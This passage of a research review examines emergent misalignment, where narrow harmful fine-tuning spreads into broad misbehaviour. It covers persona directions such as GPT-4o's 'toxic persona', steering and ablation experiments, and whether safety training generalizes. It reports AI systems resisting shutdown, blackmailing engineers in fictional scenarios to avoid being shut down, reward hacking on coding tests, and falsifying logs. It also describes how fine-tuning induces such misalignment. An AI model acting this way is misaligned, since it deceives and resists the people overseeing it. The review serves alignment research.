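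If existing features determine the spread, a model's activations before fine-tuning should partly predict where the behaviour will appear. Two studies from 2026 found that they do.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* used a model's representation of each test question before the harmful fine-tuning to predict how harmless its answers would be afterwards. The predictions accounted for 20 to 50% of the variation between questions. The paper also compared the fine-tuned models' scores on each question with the pretrained base model's and found only a weak correlation, about 0.3 on average, so misaligned models aren't simply reverting to what the base model would have said. The paper adds that if the prior determined everything, different harmful datasets would give the same model nearly identical scores on every question, and they don't.

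Li and colleagues report a higher figure, an average correlation of −0.73 between a prompt's distance from the harmful training data and the evilness of the answer, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Li and colleagues sorted 822 prompts by distance, put them into groups of up to 20 and averaged the evilness within each group. Averaging removes much of the variation between individual prompts, so −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts any single answer. They also reported the layer of the network with the strongest correlation, though many other layers showed the same trend.

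Open-endedness is a possible confounder. For the three datasets of harmful advice, prompts close to the training data also tended to be more open-ended, and "Write me a poem" leaves more room for an evil response than "translate this sentence to French", whatever the model has learned. Li and colleagues found no strong relationship between closeness and open-endedness for insecure code, so open-endedness can't explain the whole pattern.

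This seems to conflict with Awasthi and colleagues' finding that distance did not predict spillover, and that spillover could even grow as population B moved further from A. But they measured distance between raw inputs, while Li and colleagues measured it between the model's own representations. Awasthi and colleagues also moved B away by making its vectors more spread out, and so typically longer. In a linear model, longer inputs automatically produce larger changes in output. A question about loans isn't a longer vector than one about medicine in any comparable sense, so I put little weight on that part of their experiment for language models.

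Li and colleagues base their argument against persona explanations on the models they prompted to play an evil character. On average, those models showed almost no correlation between distance and evilness (−0.08, compared with −0.75 for the fine-tuned models on the same prompts). But the correlation varied widely between models. It was +0.69 for the prompted Gemma model and −0.66 for the prompted Olmo model, which is almost the same as the fine-tuned Olmo model's −0.65. So in at least one of the four models, playing an evil character produced the pattern that is supposed to rule out a persona.

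Under the two-feature calculation, a shared concept would also produce a gradual decline with distance, because a prompt that evokes the concept less strongly gets less of the behaviour. The result counts against a persona that is either fully on or fully off, but it is compatible with one that different prompts evoke to different degrees. Wang and colleagues were also able to raise or lower misalignment by adjusting persona features.

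Their stronger evidence concerns whether there is one general solution. Soligo and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on the same internal direction for misalignment. Li and colleagues compared such directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In Olmo, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. In Qwen, rewriting the medical advice as code lowered its similarity to the original to 0.46. So the models may not have a single concept of "evil" that every harmful dataset draws on. The format of the data seems to affect which existing features fine-tuning strengthens, and an invented task with an unusual format could differ from safety training for that reason alone.

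### Explaining spread and predicting it

All these accounts came after the surprising results they explain. Soligo and colleagues note that experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes current predictions as relying on heuristics from past experiments.

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) point out that persona selection, ordinary data-dependent learning and the geometry of a model's internals each imply a way to predict which datasets will have side effects. Too few examples existed to test these predictions, so they automated the search and produced 6,575 datasets that look like ordinary training data and cause one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. In 63% of trials on a sample of 64 datasets,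 machine learning researchers correctly identified a behaviour that the data would cause. A frontier language model did so in 86% of trials, and guessing would give 50%.

The search favoured datasets whose effects were hard to foresee, so 63% is probably lower than researchers would achieve on typical data. Still, the language model's score shows that the data contained usable clues. Researchers could eventually use such a collection to test whether side effects follow existing concepts. But the objection depends on how much of a behaviour appears, which is harder to predict than which behaviour appears.

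### What else disappears with the prior

A prior can confine behaviour as well as spread it. In pretraining text, people say "bless you" after a sneeze and hardly ever after a cough, so a model fine-tuned to say it after sneezes would probably say it only then. If the trained reply were "gorvel" instead, the pretraining text would contain no evidence of when people say it, and the model might produce it after coughs, hiccups or bad news.

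A familiar concept can limit how far a behaviour spreads. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* includes a model trained on recipes in which about 30% of the fish recipes had an added toxic ingredient and the other recipes were harmless. The model went on to give dangerous advice about other things when the prompt mentioned the sea. A natural interpretation is that the harmless recipes discouraged general harm, and the model's existing association between fish and the sea determined how far the behaviour extended. An invented animal would have had no such association, so the behaviour might have stayed with that animal, or the model might have failed to learn the condition and poisoned every recipe.

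The two-feature calculation missed this possibility because it kept the local feature at strength 1 throughout. Let the local feature have strength l instead, and add a feature of strength g that is present in every conversation, such as the chat format. With the smallest weights, the output in a new domain becomes:

(s² + g²) ÷ (s² + l² + g²)

Here are four cases, again with made-up strengths.

| Training content | Shared concept (s) | Local feature (l) | Present everywhere (g) | Output in a new domain |
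|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, with weak ties to its domain | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Familiar, with strong ties to its domain | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Invented, with a recognizable domain | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Invented, with a domain the model barely recognizes | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 |

If safety training resembles the first row and the experiment resembles the third, the invented task understates the spread, as the objection claims. If safety training resembles the second row and the experiment resembles the fourth, the invented task overstates the spread, because inventing the content weakened the features that would have kept the behaviour local. The direction of the error depends on the relative strengths of these features in a particular model, which have to be measured.

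## Persona directions inside the model

The strengths in that calculation were made up, but researchers can look for such features in a real model and change them. As a model processes text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called its activations, which is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A concept direction is a direction in that space that tracks a concept and changes the model's behaviour when someone strengthens or removes it. If a model has a direction for recklessness, pushing its activations along that direction should make its answers more reckless.

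### Finding a direction and testing it

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another:

direction = average activation on misaligned answers − average activation on aligned answers

The researcher has to choose the concept in advance, and the resulting direction also reflects any other difference between the two sets of answers, such as length or tone.

A sparse autoencoder avoids the choice. It is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features. Because the network can use only a few features at a time, many of them come to represent something recognizable, such as sarcasm. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, so the labels are educated guesses.

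Both methods find correlations. A feature might become more active after harmful fine-tuning because it causes the misaligned answers, or because it responds to words that such answers contain. To find out, researchers change the direction while the model is running and leave everything else alone. For a direction v of length 1, the usual changes are:

steering: new activation = old activation + α × v

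removal: new activation = old activation − (old activation · v) × v

The number α sets the strength of the push and can be negative. The dot product measures how far the activation already extends along v, so subtracting that much of v removes the part of the activation along v. A strong enough push in almost any direction will garble a model's answers, so a good experiment also includes random directions and excludes incoherent text.

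Vetter and colleagues found that the correlations alone can mislead. In four open models, they compared a harmful fine-tune with a harmless one on the same subject, to cancel out changes due to the subject. From the features that differed most, they picked about 30 per model whose labels suggested misalignment, and steered the model with each one. Only 20% produced misaligned answers, and the size of a feature's change did not predict how well it worked. Still, in the three models where they ran the comparison, the features chosen by label produced misaligned answers 2.2 to 4.6% of the time on average, compared with 0.2% or less for random features from the same group.

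### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from the model's pretraining data. They ran 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning it on wrong answers. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten that increased misalignment most. Weakening those ten features reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

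The strongest of the ten features is called the "toxic persona". In ordinary documents, it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat data, it responds to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around safety training) that ask the model to play a role. Steering with it makes GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Several of the other features concern sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. This makes sense, since people who write obviously terrible advice online are often joking.

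The features also have different effects. The toxic persona feature leads GPT-4o to recommend more crimes but not to make more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature does increase factual errors. No fine-tuned model's behavior exactly matched the effects of any single feature. So even in GPT-4o, emergent misalignment looks more like a changing mixture of personas than one persona.

The fine-tuning examples came from a model that Wang and colleagues had prompted to give wrong answers, so the examples might have carried many subtle traces of that model's behaviour. To check this, they also used reinforcement learning, in which a model is scored on its own answers. They trained OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons in text before it answers, with a grader that gave high scores to wrong answers. It became broadly misaligned too, and it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning.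 Because a score contains far less information than a written example, Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

They repeated this with a "helpful-only" o3-mini, trained without the usual safety data. It became considerably more misaligned than the safety-trained version. Safety training had made little difference when they fine-tuned GPT-4o in the ordinary way. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own answers.

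The misalignment was easy to reverse. Retraining the misaligned GPT-4o on secure code brought it back to normal, and retraining it on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, left only 0.5% misalignment after 35 small training steps. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Unrelated good examples therefore seem to suppress the broader misalignment more than they suppress the original habit of writing insecure code.

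A feature can also change before behaviour does. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Counting only misaligned answers would miss this change.

### A subspace from the untouched model

Weakening a feature in an already misaligned model shows that the feature helps produce misaligned answers, but not that the effects of fine-tuning depended on it to spread. Nadaf tested whether they did by first finding the relevant directions and then removing them throughout fine-tuning.

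Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write answers under a neutral prompt, then ran each answer back through the model twice, each time after a different system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation). One system prompt described the speaker as dangerously reckless, and the other described the same speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answer was identical in both runs, any difference in the activations had to come from the description of the speaker.

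For each of four subject areas, including code and sports, Nadaf kept the four main directions of difference, which span a small subspace of the model's 5,120 dimensions. The subspaces from different areas overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random ones. The model therefore seems to represent recklessness about code and about sports in partly the same way. About 82% of the shared persona subspace lay outside the writing-style directions that Nadaf extracted by the same method, so the similarity isn't just a matter of tone.

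After ordinary fine-tuning on harmful advice, the model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations throughout training, the model gave no misaligned answers to any of the 83 test questions. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%.

Adding the subspace to the original model, without any fine-tuning, increased misalignment instead. As Nadaf raised the strength, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.3% to 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same size produced no misalignment. Together, these results are the best available evidence that emergent misalignment can work through something the model had before the harmful fine-tuning.

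Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning, while the model was answering questions, eliminated about 36% of the misalignment. The subspace may matter more for acquiring the behaviour than for expressing it, or removal at that stage may be a weaker intervention.

In other runs, Nadaf left the activations unchanged and instead blocked the part of each weight update that lay along the subspace. This barely changed the rate, which was 26.6% with the block and 26.7% without it, plausibly because the network already had connections into the subspace and fine-tuning could activate it by changing their inputs. However, the runs with blocked updates are hard to compare with the runs with altered activations, because the former trained two kinds of weight matrix and the latter trained seven.

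The removal experiment is weaker evidence for the objection to invented content than the drop from 27.7% to 0.0% suggests. If the objection is right, a model without a suitable concept should learn the trained behaviour but show it only in the training domain. Nadaf's model didn't learn the behaviour at all, since its score for giving harmful advice in that domain fell from 0.902 to 0.000. This score came from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so it isn't independent evidence, but Nadaf acknowledges that the removal may have destroyed the model's ability to represent any bad character.

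The evidence has other limits. A random subspace probably carries much less of the model's normal activity than one the model uses, and Nadaf didn't test a subspace with equal activity. All the results come from one model that had already been through chat training, so pretraining may not have created the subspace. A first training update on ordinary chat data also pushed the model toward misaligned answers slightly more than a first update on insecure code did, so much of the early movement has nothing to do with what the data implies about its author.

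### Transplants and training methods

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, tested whether a persona direction works outside the model it came from. They took a direction from one version of Qwen2.5 and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% when they added random directions. The effect is small, and the result excludes one training run that produced too few misaligned answers to calculate a direction. Still, it suggests that the direction isn't specific to the fine-tuned model in which they found it.

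They also found that, in a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own persona direction reduced misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code didn't reduce them. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.27 after a correction for activations varying much more along some directions than others. For financial and sports advice, the correction lowered the similarity from 0.57 to 0.04. Nadaf used a different measure and found a similarity of 0.90 among models trained on medical, financial and sports advice, so researchers don't yet agree on how unified these personas are.

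Whether fine-tuning used the persona depended on the training method. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA at several ranks and with full fine-tuning. LoRA restricts weight updates, more tightly at lower ranks, while full fine-tuning can change every parameter freely.

| Training method | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% |
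| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% |

LoRA moved the activations toward the persona direction, while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away from it. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a tightly restricted update can't build a dedicated mechanism for writing insecure code, so it uses the existing persona as an easier substitute, whereas a less restricted update builds the mechanism.

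Full fine-tuning doesn't always prevent misalignment. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still led to misaligned answers about 22% of the time, and Wang and colleagues got misalignment from full fine-tuning of GPT-4o on insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that bad medical advice lies closer to general misalignment in Qwen's representations than insecure code does, and that insecure code may lie closer in GPT-4o, though they couldn't measure the latter. Misalignment also didn't decline with rank in the Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, where it stayed at about 2% or less throughout.

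These results complicate the objection because they show that familiar content doesn't guarantee broad generalization. Qwen2.5-32B started with the same concepts and was trained on the same data in every run, yet misalignment ranged from 10.4% to 0.3%. An experiment comparing familiar with invented content needs to use the same training method for both, since the method alone could produce a difference.

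Interfering with a persona direction can even increase misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the persona. Its misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%, whereas steering in random directions left it at or below the usual level. They argue that training compensates for the steering by pushing the model harder toward the persona. Nadaf's method prevents this compensation by deleting whatever the model adds along the subspace.

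### Where the directions come from

If persona directions belong to the pretraining prior, they should appear before any chat training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looked for them in saved versions of OLMo-3 and found usable ones after about 0.22% of pretraining. Personas became steerable at different times, depending on how common and simple they were in the pretraining text.

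Drake and Eberstadt also detected their persona direction in the Qwen base model, which has had no chat training. They do not claim that human writing alone created it, because modern pretraining data may include text written by earlier chatbots.

Vetter and colleagues investigated what kind of text these features respond to. They used a million web pages from an open collection as a stand-in for the pretraining data, which the developers of their four models haven't released. They took 23 features that had caused misalignment in the steering tests and ranked the pages by how strongly each feature responded. Steering with one of these features, in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, had produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. The top pages for that feature were mostly about villains, while the sarcasm features responded to a mocking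 tone on almost any subject.

Fine-tuning on a feature's top pages made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases, so the method had found relevant text. But even after a language model cleaned up the pages and matched them with suitable user questions, the highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, with 32% of answers incoherent. When a language model instead wrote new questions and answers based on the pages, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time and stayed mostly coherent. The rate was 4.0% when the new questions and answers were based on random pages.

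The villainous content therefore contributed, but only in the right form. Vetter and colleagues couldn't tell whether the question-and-answer format or the language model's phrasing made the difference. They suggest that fine-tuning attaches a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role rather than teaching the model a new one. However, they didn't retrain a model without the villain pages, so the match between features and pages is still only a correlation.

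### Closeness to the default persona

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, examined a different kind of spread, from one system prompt to others. They propose that a model has a default persona, which it shows without special instructions and which influences its more specific personas. Behaviour trained under a prompt that evokes a persona close to the default should therefore spread widely, while behaviour trained under a prompt for a very different character should mostly stay with that character.

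They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four behaviours under 15 system prompts, which made 120 fine-tuned models. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering the user, and reward hacking, which here means writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. For each model, they calculated:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

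The farther a model's average activations under a prompt were from those under the default before fine-tuning, the narrower its behaviour tended to be. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

To test whether closeness causes behaviours to spread, they first used unrelated web text to train the models to answer under a character prompt the way the models do by default, then taught the behaviours under that prompt. For a "playful mentor" character, the narrowness of reward hacking fell from 18.5 points to −0.1, so the behaviour became just as common under other prompts as under the character prompt. Narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 for flattery, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins.

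A simpler interpretation is that the extra training taught the model to ignore the character prompt, so a behaviour learned under that prompt would also appear without it. The distance measure is also ambiguous, because average activations reflect everything about a prompt, including its wording and length, and not only the persona it describes. The experiments therefore give stronger support to the claim that similar contexts share behaviour than to the claim that personas form a hierarchy.

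The goblin result is the most relevant to invented content because, although goblins are familiar, mentioning them in every answer has no obvious connection with being a helpful assistant. When Zhao and colleagues taught Llama this habit under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 60% of answers under that prompt and 50% under others. An arbitrary behaviour can apparently spread by becoming part of how the assistant normally talks. Behaviour learned from an invented task in the usual chat format could spread the same way, even if the task's words meant nothing to the model. This is an inference, because Zhao and colleagues tested new prompts but not new subjects.

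### Removing a direction and never having one

Nadaf's experiments on persona directions removed a concept and kept the training content familiar, while a prior-free task keeps all the model's concepts and makes the content unfamiliar. The villain directions are still there when a model learns about klarbus, but nothing in the data leads fine-tuning to use them.

Drake and Eberstadt report the result that best matches the objection's prediction. They removed a single persona direction while training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA, then put it back for testing. Among coherent answers in ordinary prose, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code at a similar rate (8.0%, compared with 10.4%). Removing the persona direction therefore cut misalignment in prose answers by more than half while preserving most of the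 trained behaviour, as one would expect if an existing concept had been responsible for the broader misalignment. But they did only one training run per condition, and the model still had its other concepts of malice and carelessness, which may account for the remaining 2.0%.

A model that never had the concept would be a better test, but it is hard to obtain. If personas form within the first 0.22% of pretraining, as they did in OLMo-3, then stopping pretraining early enough to avoid them would probably leave a model that can barely write. Another option is to filter the pretraining data. *Alignment Pretraining* includes a model pretrained on data from which text about AI systems had been filtered out. It still became broadly misaligned after harmful fine-tuning, as did the paper's other three models, and none of the four was consistently more resistant. This is evidence against the idea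 that stories about evil AI are necessary for the effect, but it is only weak evidence about concepts in general, since the filtered model still had ordinary ideas of harm.

Askin and colleagues used artificial pretraining data to control how much of their small model's pretraining used the kind of answer that later served as the unwanted one, varying the share from 32.5% to 100%. For an easy task, the share made little difference to how widely the unwanted answers spread after narrow fine-tuning. For a hard task, the spread relative to the change on the trained task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. They suggest that the model needs earlier practice to build the representations that carry a difficult behaviour into other domains. This result supports the objection for hard tasks, but even at the lowest setting the model had plenty of practice with the unwanted answers, so we can't tell how far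 they would have spread with none.

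## Whether safety training spreads by the same route

A developer who trains a model to be honest about medicine hopes it will also be honest about code. Most of the evidence so far comes from the opposite kind of training, in which a model trained on bad medical advice goes on to recommend crimes. Good training might not spread in the same way, because giving sound medical advice is normal for an assistant and doesn't suggest a character as unusual and recognizable as a villain.

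### The features that harmful training weakens

In their work on the toxic persona, Wang and colleagues searched GPT-4o for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. Tom Dupré la Tour, a member of that team, later searched for features that became less active and described them in OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025). He took the 1,000 features whose activity had fallen most on a small set of open-ended questions and strengthened them one at a time in the misaligned models.

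Several of these features made the models behave well again. Most of the ten best relate to answering questions or giving advice, such as advice on planning or supportive tips from a peer. One responds to sad news, which isn't obviously part of being a helpful assistant, but it may help because sounding sorry is hard to combine with gleeful malice.

The feature that had weakened most also reduced misalignment most effectively when strengthened. It brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model, with less than 1% incoherence. Strengthening any of the others made the answers less coherent. In web pages, the most effective feature responds to instructional writing for consumers. In chats, it is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply, where it is also the most active feature. Dupré la Tour calls it the "assistant persona" feature.

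Weakening the features in the original GPT-4o had much less effect. Many of the features that were best at restoring good behaviour had only a limited ability to cause bad behaviour, whereas the misaligned persona features can do both. When Dupré la Tour weakened the assistant persona feature, GPT-5 described the resulting answers as "creative, abstract, and whimsical". So weakening the assistant persona doesn't automatically make a model malicious, and the malice seems to come from other features.

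This partly supports the objection. The sparse autoencoder was trained on activations from GPT-4o's base model, so the assistant persona feature probably draws on something the model had before chat training, and it affects answers on many subjects. But Dupré la Tour restored the feature by hand after harmful training had suppressed it. He didn't test whether safety training strengthens the feature, or whether training in one domain affects others through it. OpenAI speculates that learning any new persona involves suppressing the default one. Safety training usually refines the default persona, so it might leave this feature roughly as it was.

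### Good behaviour trained in one domain

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, reports the most direct test of whether good behaviour spreads. They trained two OpenAI models by reinforcement learning, with identical data for 95% of the training. For the remaining 5%, one model got more of the standard data and the other got conversations about health, with rewards for beneficial behaviour. The health-trained model did better than the other on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Fourteen of the improvements were statistically significant, and one test showed a significant decline. The average gain was 11.3 percentage points.

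Some of these tests had little to do with medicine. In one, the models were given impossible coding tasks, which they could pass only by cheating. The health-trained model scored 0.400 for avoiding cheating, compared with 0.136 for the other model.

In a separate experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues used conversations from many domains and changed only what they rewarded. Rewarding beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and caution about serious risks, significantly improved scores on seven of ten tests. Rewarding generic helpfulness and instruction-following on the same conversations significantly improved none. Familiar subject matter and generic helpfulness were therefore not enough to produce the improvement, although helpfulness is one of the concepts through which safety training is supposed to spread.

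Jagadeesh and colleagues suspect that the gains come from broad traits that influence many behaviours, but their evidence for this is thin. Across a range of OpenAI models, scores on different alignment tests had an average rank correlation of only 0.107. They also didn't look inside the models for a persona. The health-trained model might instead have picked up a general habit from the health conversations, such as admitting what it hasn't checked, which would also help with coding tasks.

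Safety training on familiar content can also fail to spread, as Anthropic found with Claude 4. Nearly all of the model's safety training data was ordinary chats. In fictional scenarios where it could act on its own with software tools, it still sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in dramatic stories. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI character wasn't called Claude. The effect of the safety training was apparently tied in part to the character's name, as a persona explanation would predict, which limited how far it spread.

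Part of the failure came from the narrow format of the chat exercises. Anthropic added tool definitions and made the system prompts more varied, without changing what the users asked for. Training on the revised exercises substantially reduced misbehaviour in the scenarios with tools.

Kutasov and colleagues then compared different kinds of training data. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted a similar temptation reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's responses also discussed its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. The best results came from chats in which a user, not the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. Three million tokens of these chats reduced misbehaviour as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on the test, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment.

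So the same good behaviour can spread a little or a lot, depending on the explanations in the data. Explanations may help by connecting the behaviour to concepts such as honesty and harm, which also apply in other situations. If so, an invented rule with no rationale resembles the least effective of these datasets, and adding reasons alone might make it spread further. But Kutasov and colleagues didn't test invented rules, and the better responses may also have differed in other ways.

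Good behaviour can also spread to situations where it does harm. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned models on examples that were all appropriate in their original context. On a different set of questions about gender equality, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%. For privacy, it rose from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. The models had carried the behaviour into situations where it was wrong. If they had learned a general lesson about good conduct, these rates should have stayed low.

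### Compassion, spreadsheets and politics

Traits outside the usual aims of safety training leave more room for change. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) chose to study compassion for animals partly for this reason. Midtraining is extra training on documents between pretraining and fine-tuning. They wrote roughly 2,700 documents that associated concern for animal welfare with good results, such as efficiency and innovation, without telling the reader to care about animals. They then trained Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on these documents.

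The documents were only about animals, but the model also became more compassionate toward humans than a control model trained on documents about urban density (p = 0.007). The difference remained after ordinary fine-tuning. Brazilek and Tidmarsh report that the compassion also extended to the unfamiliar and fictional species in the animal test. A model can apparently apply a familiar value to an invented creature, provided that it recognizes the creature as something that might suffer.

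The model's scores for power-seeking, willingness to accept correction and resistance to jailbreaks didn't change significantly. One would expect this if the training strengthened a concept of compassion rather than a general concept of being good. But the test of human compassion had only 15 questions, and the paper doesn't correct for the many comparisons it makes.

The compassion of the model trained on documents also faded, with its score on the animal test falling from 76.8% to 52.2% after 5,000 samples of ordinary fine-tuning. The score of a model trained on questions and answers rose from 40.4% to 51.7%. The initial gap isn't just due to format, because the first model had seen far more relevant text (5.12 million tokens, compared with 0.19 million). A developer who tested only the finished model would find almost no advantage from the documents.

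*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested preferences with no moral content. The researchers generated dialogues in which one character helps another with a spreadsheet or a personal crisis, then added narration that implied, through body language alone, which kind of task the helper enjoyed. The helper gave good advice in either case. They fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6, an open model, on 4,000 such stories and asked the assistant to choose between tasks.

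| Fine-tuning stories | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over comforting films and books |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral narration | 43% | 36% |
| Helper enjoys spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper dislikes spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The last column tests spread, because no story involved either kind of task. Compared with neutral stories, stories that taught a liking for spreadsheets raised the choice of spreadsheets by 23 points and of logic puzzles by 25, so the preference spread almost completely. Stories that taught a dislike lowered the choice of spreadsheets by 27 points but of logic puzzles by only 4. The choice of logic puzzles could have fallen much further, so a floor effect can't explain the difference. Opposite lessons taught by nearly identical stories can evidently spread to very different extents.

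Another experiment in *Story Imprinting* gives better evidence about the route. In the stories, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters started talking about crows. After fine-tuning on both sets of stories, the assistant adopted the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. The researchers also swapped the habits to check that the difference didn't come from the topics themselves. A system prompt that made the assistant dismissive reversed the preference. Bees have no natural connection with helpfulness, so the model must have used the resemblance between the assistant and the helpful characters. An existing persona can therefore spread neutral behaviour as well as harmful behaviour.

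Political views also spread well beyond their original subject. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers in dry academic prose. The models moved in the same political direction on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. Their opinions of jigsaw puzzles barely changed, so the fine-tuning hadn't just shifted opinions on everything. Showing the original model a few training examples in its prompt produced a smaller shift in the same direction. This suggests the association already existed and fine-tuning amplified it.

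Graham and colleagues also rewrote the answers in ChatGPT's usual conversational tone while keeping their content, and the shift became weaker. Perhaps the familiar tone was evidence of the ordinary assistant, which made the model less likely to infer a different character. Safety training usually uses that tone, so it may produce less visible spread than an experiment with a more distinctive voice suggests.

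*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that political views trained into a model weaken as questions become less related in meaning to the training data, but still affect results on a separate task that measures gender bias. The researchers also trained models on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. This training changed the models' attitudes on direct questions, but not on loosely related ones, and didn't change their behaviour on other tasks.

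This last result seems to conflict with the spread of compassion from animals to humans, since both studies trained on synthetic documents. One difference is that Brazilek and Tidmarsh tried to teach an attitude that recurs across many subjects, while the other study's documents taught beliefs about particular industries. In a separate comparison, Brazilek and Tidmarsh found more compassion when the documents attributed it to AI assistants. A model's belief about the world may not affect its conduct until something connects the belief to the assistant's character.

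### Documents about well-behaved AIs

*Alignment Pretraining* made that connection much earlier in training, by changing how the pretraining text portrayed AIs. Tice and colleagues pretrained one model with extra documents about AIs that behave well and another with extra documents about AIs that behave badly. In each case, the extra documents made up about 1% of the training text. They then gave the base models scenarios with a good option and a bad one.

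| Text about AI in pretraining | Bad choices on questions the documents covered | Bad choices on questions they didn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about bad AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about good AIs | 9% | 6% |

The effect of the good examples carried over almost completely to new questions, while the effect of the bad ones didn't carry over at all. This is the opposite of what one might expect from research on emergent misalignment. But the questions were all multiple-choice scenarios about AI safety, so even the new ones were quite close to the training documents. Some of the benefit lasted through later fine-tuning. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model pretrained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on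 ordinary text.

Even so, all four models became broadly misaligned after harmful fine-tuning. If the good documents had strengthened the same concept that harmful training acts on, they should have offered some protection. This is mild evidence that good and harmful training use partly different features, which fits the finding that the assistant persona feature is much better at preventing misalignment than at causing it.

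Jagadeesh and colleagues did see some protection. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, their model's average score on three broad alignment tests fell by 0.26 less than a comparison model's. But the comparison model hadn't gone through the same long stage of reinforcement learning, and the researchers acknowledge that any reinforcement learning might have provided this protection.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested documents from *Alignment Pretraining* on a model about the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model. One run trained on 230,000 documents about good AIs, another trained on 230,000 about bad AIs, and a third skipped this stage. All three models then learned to reason about mathematics, code and other questions, with no safety training.

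The model trained on good examples did best on the original multiple-choice questions. On chat tests, which covered topics such as deception and following OpenAI's rules for its models, it did at least as well as the model trained without the documents. On tests where it acted as an agent, such as by writing and testing code, it had no clear advantage overall. It did best at not falsifying logs and worst at verifying long documents honestly.

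The model trained on bad examples did worst on the multiple-choice questions, as expected. But it did at least as well on the chat tests as the model that wasn't trained on the documents. It beat the model trained on good examples on a test of concern for human well-being, though it did worse on a blackmail scenario. On the agentic tests, its average was about the same as the other two models' averages.

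Since both kinds of document helped on the chat tests, the improvement there probably didn't come from copying well-behaved AIs. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment in any form made the topic more salient, so the model learned good behaviour more efficiently in later training. If so, existing knowledge would matter in a different way, because the model would need the concept of an AI behaving badly but wouldn't need to identify with that character.

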